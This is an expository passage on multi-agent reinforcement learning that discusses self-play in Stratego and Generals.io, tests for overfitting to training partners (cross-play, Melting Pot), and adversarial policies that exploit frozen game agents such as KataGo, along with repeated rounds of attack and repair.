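### Ataraxos and larger games

Stratego has more than 10³³ possible piece configurations, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, a Stratego system, without an opponent pool. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from games between current or nearly current policies.

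An entropy bonus keeps the piece arrangements varied. The move network is pulled toward a reference policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The bonus and the pull both weaken during training, and the move network's learning rate falls too. If the pull weakened too slowly, play remained underdeveloped. If it weakened too quickly, the policy improved at first but then lost its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Tests with three seeds confirmed that the gradual reductions in the pull and the learning rate both mattered.

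Training took 163 million games over one week on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training another network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces took four days on four GPUs. The whole system cost less than $8,000 to train. The system then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the system would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

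Ataraxos also searches before each move, so the match tested self-play training and search together. In Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, the researchers tested the trained policy without search. It won all three of its 50-game series against top players, by 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, with the remaining games drawn.

A fixed model of an opponent can still cause overfitting during search. The search simulates both players with the trained move network, which no longer changes, and a penalty keeps the chosen move close to what that network would play. With the penalty, search raised the system's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without it, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share.

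The comparison with DeepNash is less certain. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and ranked third, but Sokota and colleagues say most top players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works. Both use regularised self-play, so a match would not have tested whether an opponent pool helps.

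Generals.io, a strategy game in which players cannot see most of the map, is another example. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus, always playing against its current policy. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues deployed a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early stage of training, the averaged network beat the latest network at every checkpoint they tested, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suggest that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the current policy no longer meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of old snapshots without using them as opponents. They did not test a pool of old snapshots with the same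 computing budget.

### Limits of the case

The strongest measurements of exploitability come from games small enough to solve for an exact best response. Agents have done well against people in Stratego and Generals.io, which are much larger, but those results don't establish low exploitability. Even superhuman Go programs trained by self-play have had weaknesses that a specially trained attacker can exploit.

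*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that the small games require little exploration to find rare rewards, which may also make them easy. In Generals.io, an untrained agent almost never found the opponent's base on a full-size map, a problem self-play alone did not solve, so the researchers first placed the two bases close together.

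*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) gives some evidence in favour of opponent pools. In a simple fighting game where attacks and defences beat one another in cycles, agents trained against a prioritised pool of past checkpoints beat agents trained with two versions of PPO. But when the researchers trained attackers to measure exploitability, they found no significant difference between the pool agents and either PPO version. They had tuned all the methods only lightly, so the results don't show how the methods compare at their best.

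An entropy bonus might also hurt in the same game. One special attack requires holding the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then releasing it with a direction. Half the actions hold the button and a third release it correctly, so a random player's chance of completing the sequence is (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%. One version of PPO briefly learned the move and then lost it. McDonald and colleagues warn that stronger entropy regularisation could make such moves even harder to keep.

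The case for damping also applies only to two-player zero-sum games, because the guarantee that comes with equilibrium play does not extend to games with more players or partly shared interests. In a fully cooperative game, an entropy bonus could hurt because it keeps policies close to uniform early in training. In the climbing game, this leads the learner towards the lower payoff of 7.

The method can still be useful where its theory does not apply. Sokota and colleagues applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and averaged 24.65 points out of 25 in two-player games. Their agents also beat the best previous programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. But the Hanabi agents played with partners from the same training process, so their scores do not measure how well they would play with other partners.

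### When to freeze the opponent anyway

Freezing is the natural choice when the trainer cannot update the opponent, as with a scripted program, a model available only through another company's service, or a policy built to imitate people. Overfitting to that opponent is still a risk if the learner will later face others.

Measuring exploitability also requires a frozen target. If the target kept learning, the attacker's score would reflect a series of different policies. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in small games. In larger ones, it trains a new PPO attacker against a fixed copy of the policy at each checkpoint. The attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. McDonald and colleagues train three attackers against each final policy, so one failed run is less likely to make a weak policy look safe.

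A pool of frozen opponents is useful when self-play repeatedly loses skills or when a trained attacker keeps finding the same weakness. In a two-player zero-sum game, though, a trainer should first try a stronger entropy bonus and smaller updates, because these take fewer resources than maintaining a pool.

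## Testing whether an agent has overfitted to its training partners

An agent can score well with the opponents or partners it trained with and badly with new ones, whether or not it trained with an opponent pool. You can't detect this from its training scores, because they don't include any games with new opponents or partners.

### How partner overfitting arises

Suppose one agent chops onions in a simulated kitchen and another makes soup. The chopper always leaves the onions on the left counter and steps aside when the two meet in the doorway. The soup maker learns to fetch onions from the left and walk straight through the doorway.

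A new chopper can make the soup maker fail in two ways. If the chopper uses the right counter, the soup maker faces a situation it never encountered in training. If the chopper doesn't step aside, the soup maker is in a familiar situation, but the action that used to work now blocks the doorway.

Both failures follow from the way policy-gradient methods learn. If the learner plays π and its partner plays σ, the direction of the update is:

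$$\nabla J(\pi) \propto \sum_s d_{\pi,\sigma}(s) \sum_a Q_{\pi,\sigma}(s,a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here *d*(*s*) is how often state *s* comes up when these two policies play together, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return after action *a* in that state. Both depend on the partner. A state that never comes up has *d*(*s*) = 0, so it contributes nothing to the update, and in the other states *Q* measures only how well an action works with this partner.

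A neural network's behaviour still changes in states it doesn't visit during training, because every update alters parameters that affect many states. These changes may happen to help, but if they don't, training provides no reward in those states to correct them.

The same thing happens with a partner that is still learning, once its habits settle.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes an experiment that can help distinguish missing experience from incompatible conventions as causes of failure with new partners. The researchers train ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that starts some games from unusual states. To collect these states, they pair up separately trained agents and save every tenth state of their games. They repeat this ten times during training. Each agent still trains only with itself, so it can't learn another agent's conventions. If the second group works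 better with new partners than the first, missing experience was at least part of the problem. Any gap that remains may come from incompatible conventions.

### Four tests

A trainer can check for overfitting with four tests, each of which covers something the others can miss:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Older snapshots from the same run | forgetting and cycles | habits that lasted the whole run |
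| Policies from other runs | conventions that differ between runs | habits that every run learns |
| Held-out opponents of other kinds | failures against the styles in the test set | failures against other styles |
| A newly trained best response | weaknesses an adversary can exploit | incompatible conventions, and weaknesses the attacker doesn't find |

The four tests are ordered roughly by how much extra work and computation they need. The snapshots are already on disk, and researchers usually train several seeds anyway. Held-out opponents take time to build, and a best response needs a new training run for every agent under test. The agent's parameters stay frozen in all four tests, so it can't improve during testing.

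### Older snapshots

In a competitive game, the trainer plays the final policy against snapshots from the whole run and looks at the worst result as well as the average. The worst result matters because an agent that always beats nine snapshots and always loses to the tenth still has a 90% average win rate.

Cooperative games need a different comparison, because a low score with an old partner may only mean that the partner is less skilled. Suppose a partner saved early in training scored 80 points with the learner at that time, but scores only 30 with the final learner. The partner hasn't changed and the learner has had more practice, so the learner has probably forgotten something or moved to a different convention.

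This test can't reveal a habit that lasted the whole run. If two agents settled on using the left counter before the first snapshot, every later pairing would work, but they would still coordinate poorly with a new partner that used the right counter.

### Cross-play between training runs

The next test uses partners from separate training runs. Lanctot and colleagues call their version joint-policy correlation. They repeat the training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then pair every player 1 policy with every player 2 policy for 100 episodes and record the average combined reward in a table. The diagonal cells show the rewards for policies that trained together, and the other cells show the rewards for policies from different runs.

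If *D̄* is the average of the diagonal and *Ō* is the average of the other cells, the proportional loss is:

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

One of their games is laser tag, in which an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, agents scored an average of 30.44 when playing with their training partners and 20.03 when playing with agents they hadn't trained with. The loss is (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44 = 0.342, or about a third of their reward.

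Each policy appears once on the diagonal and as often as every other policy off it, so both averages come from the same policies in different pairings. The unfamiliar partners were therefore no weaker on average than the familiar ones.

The researchers compared agents that learned together with agents that trained against mixtures of policies, using deep cognitive hierarchies with ten levels:

| Game | Learned together: same run | Other runs | Loss | Trained on mixtures: same run | Other runs | Loss |
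|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 0.055 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 0.150 |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.007 |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

The loss was greatest on the largest laser tag map, where each agent sees the smallest share of its surroundings. It almost disappeared in gathering and pathfinding. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so it matters little who the other player is.

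The agents with losses of 0.342 and 0.717 learned at the same time as their partners, and none of them trained against a frozen policy. The agents with much lower losses trained against mixtures that included stored, slightly outdated copies. In this experiment, overfitting came from training with a single partner, and a wider set of partners reduced it.

The proportional loss can mislead without the averages behind it. In laser tag, training on mixtures raised the score with strangers from 20.03 to 26.63 on the smallest map and from 5.71 to 15.90 on the largest. In pathfinding, the loss also fell, and agents no longer did worse with strangers than with their training partners, but only because their scores dropped with both. Their score with strangers fell from 106.32 to 91.49.

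The low losses partly depend on using the whole mixture at test time. When the researchers tested only the highest-level policy, the loss on the smallest map rose from 0.055 to 0.147, and on a medium-sized map it was 0.27. On the largest map it was 0.118, slightly below the mixture's 0.150. All three losses are still well below those of agents that learned together. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the full mixture's loss was 0.246 with three levels, 0.156 with five and 0.150 with ten.

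In a zero-sum game, the players' combined reward is always zero, so it can't be used to detect overfitting. One player's reward isn't enough either, because if both players play worse against strangers, the effects can cancel out. For competitive games, the trainer should look at how each policy does against each stranger.

Games with more players need larger tables. Four players and five runs give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and only five of these consist of agents that trained together. Lanctot and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the rest.

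### How large the gap is in recent work

Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, still produces large gaps. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports these average scores for independent agents trained with PPO, over ten seeds:

| Kitchen | Same run | Other runs | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter circuit | 158 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Coordination ring | 287 | 41 | 0.86 |
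| Cramped room | 253 | 187 | 0.26 |

The agents' highest score in the first column is on the coordination ring, but they lose six-sevenths of it with a new partner.

Other tasks show no such gap. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers from five seeds and found that they did about as well among drivers from other seeds as among copies of themselves.

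With few seeds, one failed run can distort the result. In a table of *D* runs, each run takes part in 2/*D* of the pairings between different runs, which is 40% with five runs and 20% with ten. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) gives an example in which three bad seeds could have made a sound implementation look poor. Printing the whole table makes such runs easy to spot.

Good cross-play scores don't rule out overfitting, because separate runs can learn the same habit. If ten runs of the climbing game all settle on the payoff of 7, their agents get 7 in every pairing, the same as in self-play. Any of these agents would get −30 with a partner that had learned to play for 11.

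### Territory Paint Wars and the random opponent

The third test uses opponents that come from outside the training method. The easiest one to build chooses its actions at random.

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, used a random opponent to find a failure that didn't show up in the self-play scores. Two agents paint tiles on a 10 × 10 grid and can lock a tile so that the other can't repaint it. Whoever owns more tiles after 250 steps wins. Both agents trained with PPO and kept learning throughout.

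After 8,000 games, the tested agent beat a random opponent 73.5% of the time. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, far worse than a random player would do. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. Singh attributes this to the two agents adapting to each other equally fast, so that neither gained an advantage while both became worse at playing anyone else.

The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run, and ordinary forgetting could also have contributed. A match between the agent from game 12,000 and its snapshot from game 8,000 would show whether it had become weaker in general.

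Singh then replaced the learning opponent with a random one in 20% of training games. Across ten seeds, the agents beat the random opponent 77.1% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. However, the random opponent was no longer held out, since each agent had played it in about 2,400 of its 12,000 training games. The result shows that mixing helped the agents beat an opponent they had trained against, but not that they would do better against a third kind of player.

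Mixing was also not enough on its own. In one run, Singh kept the random opponents but stopped rescaling the agent's inputs to a common range. At one stage the agent won 97–100% of its recent training games, but at the end it beat the random opponent only 12.6% of the time. So a high win rate in training can be as misleading as one near 50%.

Losing to a random opponent is strong evidence of a problem, but an agent can beat one and still have overfitted. A random player doesn't plan, set traps or punish mistakes, and it rarely reaches the positions a skilled opponent would create. The test is useless in rock-paper-scissors because every policy averages zero against a uniformly random player.

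A better test set would also include scripted players with different styles, agents trained by another algorithm and, where possible, people. The trainer should choose these opponents before training and not use their results to tune the agent, since repeated tuning gradually fits the agent to the test opponents too.

### Melting Pot's held-out populations

Melting Pot is a public set of tests built on this principle. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with over 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Some games are purely competitive or cooperative, but in most of them the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

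Melting Pot lets researchers train their agents on a game as much as they like. It then tests the agents in a mix with a "background population" of bots that they did not train with. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots' rewards.

The tested agents are the majority in resident scenarios, where they have to cope with a few newcomers, and the minority in visitor scenarios, where they may have to follow local customs. One visitor scenario uses a berry-farming game in which everyone benefits if the whole group plants the same colour. It places four agents that prefer red berries among twelve bots that plant green ones, and the four do best by planting green too.

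The designers train bots to produce particular behaviours, sometimes combining several with a short script. In a game about keeping a river clean, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning. Such bots can test how an agent responds to conditional cooperation, which it may never have met during training.

Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard kinds of agent, with three runs per game and a billion steps per agent. With the new populations, the agents scored close to random play in the cooking games, a capture-the-flag game and a spatial version of rock-paper-scissors. They did better than random in most of the other games, but still had plenty of room to improve.

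In one cooking scenario, a random agent beat all the trained ones. The partner bots already knew how to cook, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. An agent can therefore score well without skill, and a low score can mean that an agent hindered its partners.

Melting Pot's scores can also make ordinary agents look better than they are. It puts scores on a scale from the worst agent to the best, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. In some scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random, so the top of the scale was too low.

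Some papers that use Melting Pot also skip this test. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates its agents on the original games and leaves out the held-out scenarios. That suits its purpose of measuring cooperation within a team, but its scores don't measure how the agents would do with partners they hadn't trained with.

### The Melting Pot contest

A 2023 contest showed that competitors can overfit even to a held-out test. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams entered the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios across four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

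The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules tailored to each game, including functions for telling its own team's agents apart from the background bots. Videos of the entries show that this kind of distinction can lead teammates to work together against a bot. In a territory game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only bot and then divided the land between them. The score counted only the team's own rewards, so cooperating with the bot had no value in itself.

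The scenarios were also not fully held out. Before the final, teams had ten days to adjust their entries using scores from 12 of the 51 scenarios. The organisers concluded that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones, and that some entries had overfitted to the evaluation metric. They suggest using more varied scenarios, ranking entries separately for each game, and measuring how well the background bots perform.

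Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*. They estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that required a particular ability, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and in scenarios that required none of these abilities. The top entries stood out mainly in the scenarios that required none. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some abilities were tested in only a few scenarios.

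Trivedi and colleagues call Melting Pot an unsolved problem, and more recent work has tested too little of it to change that. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) introduces agents that infer what a partner is doing when they can see only part of the map. They had the highest average score of the methods compared, but the tests covered only one Melting Pot game and two other cooking games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the organisers' successor to the contest, which tests language-model agents, again with unfamiliar partners.

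### A newly trained best response

Testing against held-out opponents covers only the styles that someone thought to include. The last test freezes the agent and trains a new opponent to beat it, to estimate how exploitable the agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found that such estimates approached the exact values in small games. In large games, the opponents they trained also learned to exploit strong agents.

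These results can differ greatly from ordinary test scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a two-player fighting game, new attackers beat independently trained PPO agents in 96% of games on one side and 91% on the other. Agents trained with a league or PSRO were harder to exploit. People could still beat the evaluated agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

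Repeating the test on several snapshots shows whether training is removing weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. New opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early snapshot but about 0.25 against later ones.

It helps to train more than one kind of attacker, since one may miss a weakness that another would find. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compares an attacker that treats the agent as a black box with one that starts from the agent's own networks and continues training.

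In games with more than two players, an agent can also be hard to exploit even if it doesn't play well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of agents that all play a fixed list of moves and unite against any player that departs from it. A newcomer can't profit by departing from the list, but the agents may have learned little else about the game.

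Testing a cooperative agent with a partner newly trained to play with it can hide overfitting, because the partner learns whatever convention the agent already uses. Cross-play and held-out partners avoid this because neither side has adapted to the other.

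## Training an attacker against a frozen agent, and then repairing the agent

An attacker trained to measure a frozen agent's exploitability also shows how to beat that agent, and the trainer can use this to repair the agent. Researchers call such an attacker an adversarial policy, meaning a policy trained to make one particular agent fail. They call the agent under attack the victim.

### Simulated robots that win lying down

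In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained with PPO against a frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim had. It had no access to the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of the game, which was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

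A frozen victim is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

In one game, a two-legged runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker from Bansal's collection stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the attacker never touched it.

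To find out why, the researchers hid the attacker from the runner's view. They replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else:

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see its opponent | 78% | at most 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see an ordinary blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the attacker, so the attacker must have been winning through what the runner saw. Seeing something unfamiliar wasn't enough to make the runner lose, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against it.

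The attack worked less well in other games. In humanoid sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Attacks on four-legged sumo robots did even worse. Gleave and colleagues suspect that an attack is easier when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. The victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions, but only 15 for a four-legged opponent's. A four-legged robot is also harder to tip over, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

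The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the frozen attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from nearly 90% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mix of both opponents mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose nine percentage points, to 57%.

Neither repair protected the runners against new attackers; the repairs seem to have removed one weakness but left another. New attackers trained against frozen copies of the repaired runners won at least as often as the first attacker had, by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

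### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. Before each move it searches ahead, using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its search budget is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

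The attacker used most of KataGo's own training method, with three changes:

- **It learned only from its own moves.** In ordinary self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves. Here the other side was a frozen copy of KataGo. Learning from KataGo's moves would have taught the attacker to imitate its victim.
- **It searched with two networks.** When the attacker looked ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's for KataGo's replies. It therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it never needed to read the network's parameters.
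- **It faced a series of frozen victims.** To suit a beginner, training started with an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, the trainer moved it on to a later version or a larger search budget.

The first attacker learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the strict computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can keep a player from scoring a whole area. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the area were safe, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected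 version.

A new attacker, trained in the same way against the protected KataGo, learned a very different strategy. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

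This "cyclic" attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule. It used 600 visits per move in each of these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search makes the attack less reliable, but KataGo still loses most games at any practical amount of search. KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

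The attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train on Nvidia V100 chips. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate puts it at 10%. The share matters because a program trained for longer than KataGo could beat it by being stronger overall. A copy of KataGo would need 100% of the compute and win half its games, so the attacker's 97% win rate with 10–14% of the compute suggests that it exploits a specific weakness.

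The attacker's games against amateurs are better evidence. It loses to them, even though it beats KataGo and they have no chance against KataGo. A rating based only on games among strong programs would not have revealed this cycle.

People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move without help from a computer.

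### Training on positions from known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began repairing it by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo still played both sides, so this method needs a collection of positions but no attacker during training. The developers added more positions as players found new versions of the attack, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

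The repair worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against frozen copies of the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

More training on such positions might have closed the gap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. In their introduction, they report that further training raised the original attacker's win rate against a repaired KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the defender's compute. They don't give a search budget for that figure, but they do for their detailed results:

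| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Attack | Attacker's compute, as share of KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 9% | 75% |
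| May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 9% | 56% |

The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. Without that earlier training, the attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total. The researchers stopped training the attacker while its win rate was still rising.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence that apparently relies on taking one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had looked lost. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. The gift attack was much weaker when KataGo searched more.

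In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to the training games. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The May attacker in the table then won with a larger, longer ring. Each repair worked against the attacks whose positions KataGo had trained on but left it open to a variation.

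Tseng and colleagues didn't attack the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show how robust current versions are.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Collecting positions by hand is slow, and it leaves the defender one step behind. Tseng and colleagues automated the process with staged training. They started with the June 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two steps:

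1. **Repair.** Freeze the latest attacker. The victim plays 18% of its games against it and the other 82% against itself, until its win rate against the attacker stops rising.
2. **Attack.** Freeze the repaired victim. Train the attacker against it until the attacker wins most games at a chosen search budget or the compute for that round runs out.

The self-play games keep the victim good at ordinary Go. Each one also yields twice as much data as a game against the attacker, because the victim learns from both sides' moves. With an 82:18 split of games, about 90% of the victim's training moves therefore come from self-play and 10% from games against the attacker.

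The victim soon won over 95% of its games against each new attacker, playing at 256 visits per move. It also kept beating earlier attackers, even though it no longer played them in training. Its training data still contained the old games, which probably helped as a pool of old opponents would.

After nine repairs, the researchers tested the final victim against three attackers it had never met. One came from continuing the sequence for a ninth attack. The other two never saw the victims from rounds 1 to 8. One of these started from the early version of the original attacker, and the other from the finished version. All three used 600 visits per move:

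| Attacker | Compute, as share of victim's | Wins at 512 victim visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the sequence | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from the early version | under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, from the finished version | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

Nine rounds of repair gave some protection. The two new attackers beat the repaired KataGo easily at 512 victim visits but almost never at 4,096, where the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo. Their wins did not come only from searching more than the victim, since the 81% attacker still won 13% of games at 512 victim visits when it did no search at all.

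That protection has limits. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against victims using up to 512. It also took much more compute to train than the new attackers. Its 26% share includes the original attack and all nine rounds of attacker training.

The repairs made the agent weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any human. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the repaired version.

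### Replacing the network

All nine attackers in the sequence used some kind of ring, but they varied its position, its size, and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person who knows to capture the group inside the ring can beat all nine, so it is odd that a program with superhuman skill has to learn each variation separately.

KataGo's developer suggested that the design of the program's convolutional network might be responsible. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe. That method could fail when the group forms a large ring.

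Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from KataGo. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professional players.

A cyclic attacker beat this transformer program too, winning 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Adapting the original attacker took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program itself. Even before any adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it loses to amateurs.

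A convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation. The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better, but the researchers doubt that a few more layers would help. Their program also lost to the attack on 13 × 13 boards, and it misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where distances are much shorter. They also cite another group's network that combines both designs, which was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some cyclic positions.

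### Too few kinds of attacker

Another explanation is that the victims trained against too narrow a range of attacks. This fits how they learned to beat each frozen attacker and then lost to the next. There is also some direct evidence that variety helped. Over the first four rounds, the victims got steadily better at resisting the cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 KataGo, which they had never trained against. They did not improve further against it in later rounds.

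The attackers may have varied less than one would expect from nine rounds. Each started from the previous one, and the first started from the original cyclic attacker, so the victims never trained against anything like the gift attack. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers also did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat when those victims used 16 or more visits, so those rounds may have taught the victim little.

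More rounds would take a lot of compute, because training attackers takes far more than repairing the victim. Over the nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to produce attacks with less compute. Samvelyan describes one possible approach, MADRID, which searches for situations where a frozen agent plays badly, without training an attacker.

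### Self-play as a cause

The cyclic attack also works on other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play much as KataGo did. After the transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. When a program only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits, training gives it little incentive to explore unusual positions. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, training doesn't penalize building one.

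More self-play did not solve the problem. As the transformer grew stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A proper test would require training a Go program of similar strength against more varied opponents and then attacking it with the same compute.

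Gleave's results suggest that adding old snapshots would not be enough. Training against past opponents did not protect many of the robots, perhaps because none of those opponents had tried anything like lying on the ground.

### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a wider set of opponents in two small games. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of *n* opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. The protagonist and the opponents took turns training, each side against the other's frozen policies.

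Every opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so the total compute was *n* + 1 times the protagonist's. Afterwards, the researchers froze five protagonists in each setting and trained three new attackers against each protagonist.

One game was a version of laser tag in which a player also loses a point when hit. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to get ahead of agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps, although some agents were much harder to beat than others. Attackers needed nearly twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but agents trained with larger populations generally took longer to beat.

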